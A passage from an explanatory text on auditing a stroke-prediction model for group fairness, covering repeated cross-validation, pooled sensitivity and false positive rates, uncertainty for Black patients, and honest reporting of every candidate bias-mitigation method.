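4. Repeat for each part, then calculate every group's sensitivity and false positive rate from the pooled predictions.

Every stroke then counts once in the audit, and none influences the choice of the model it is used to test. The interval around the sensitivity estimate for Black patients would still extend about 8 points in each direction. The result describes the selection procedure rather than one final model. If the ten rounds pick ten different methods, the choice depends mostly on chance, and the developer has little reason to prefer any of them to the unmodified model.

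The developer should also keep the list of candidate methods short and choose each one to address a suspected cause of the gap, such as too few records or biased labels. Publishing the results of every candidate would help readers judge how much of the best result could be due to chance. Reporting each group's error rates alongside the gap would show whether a method closes the gap by making the model worse for everyone.
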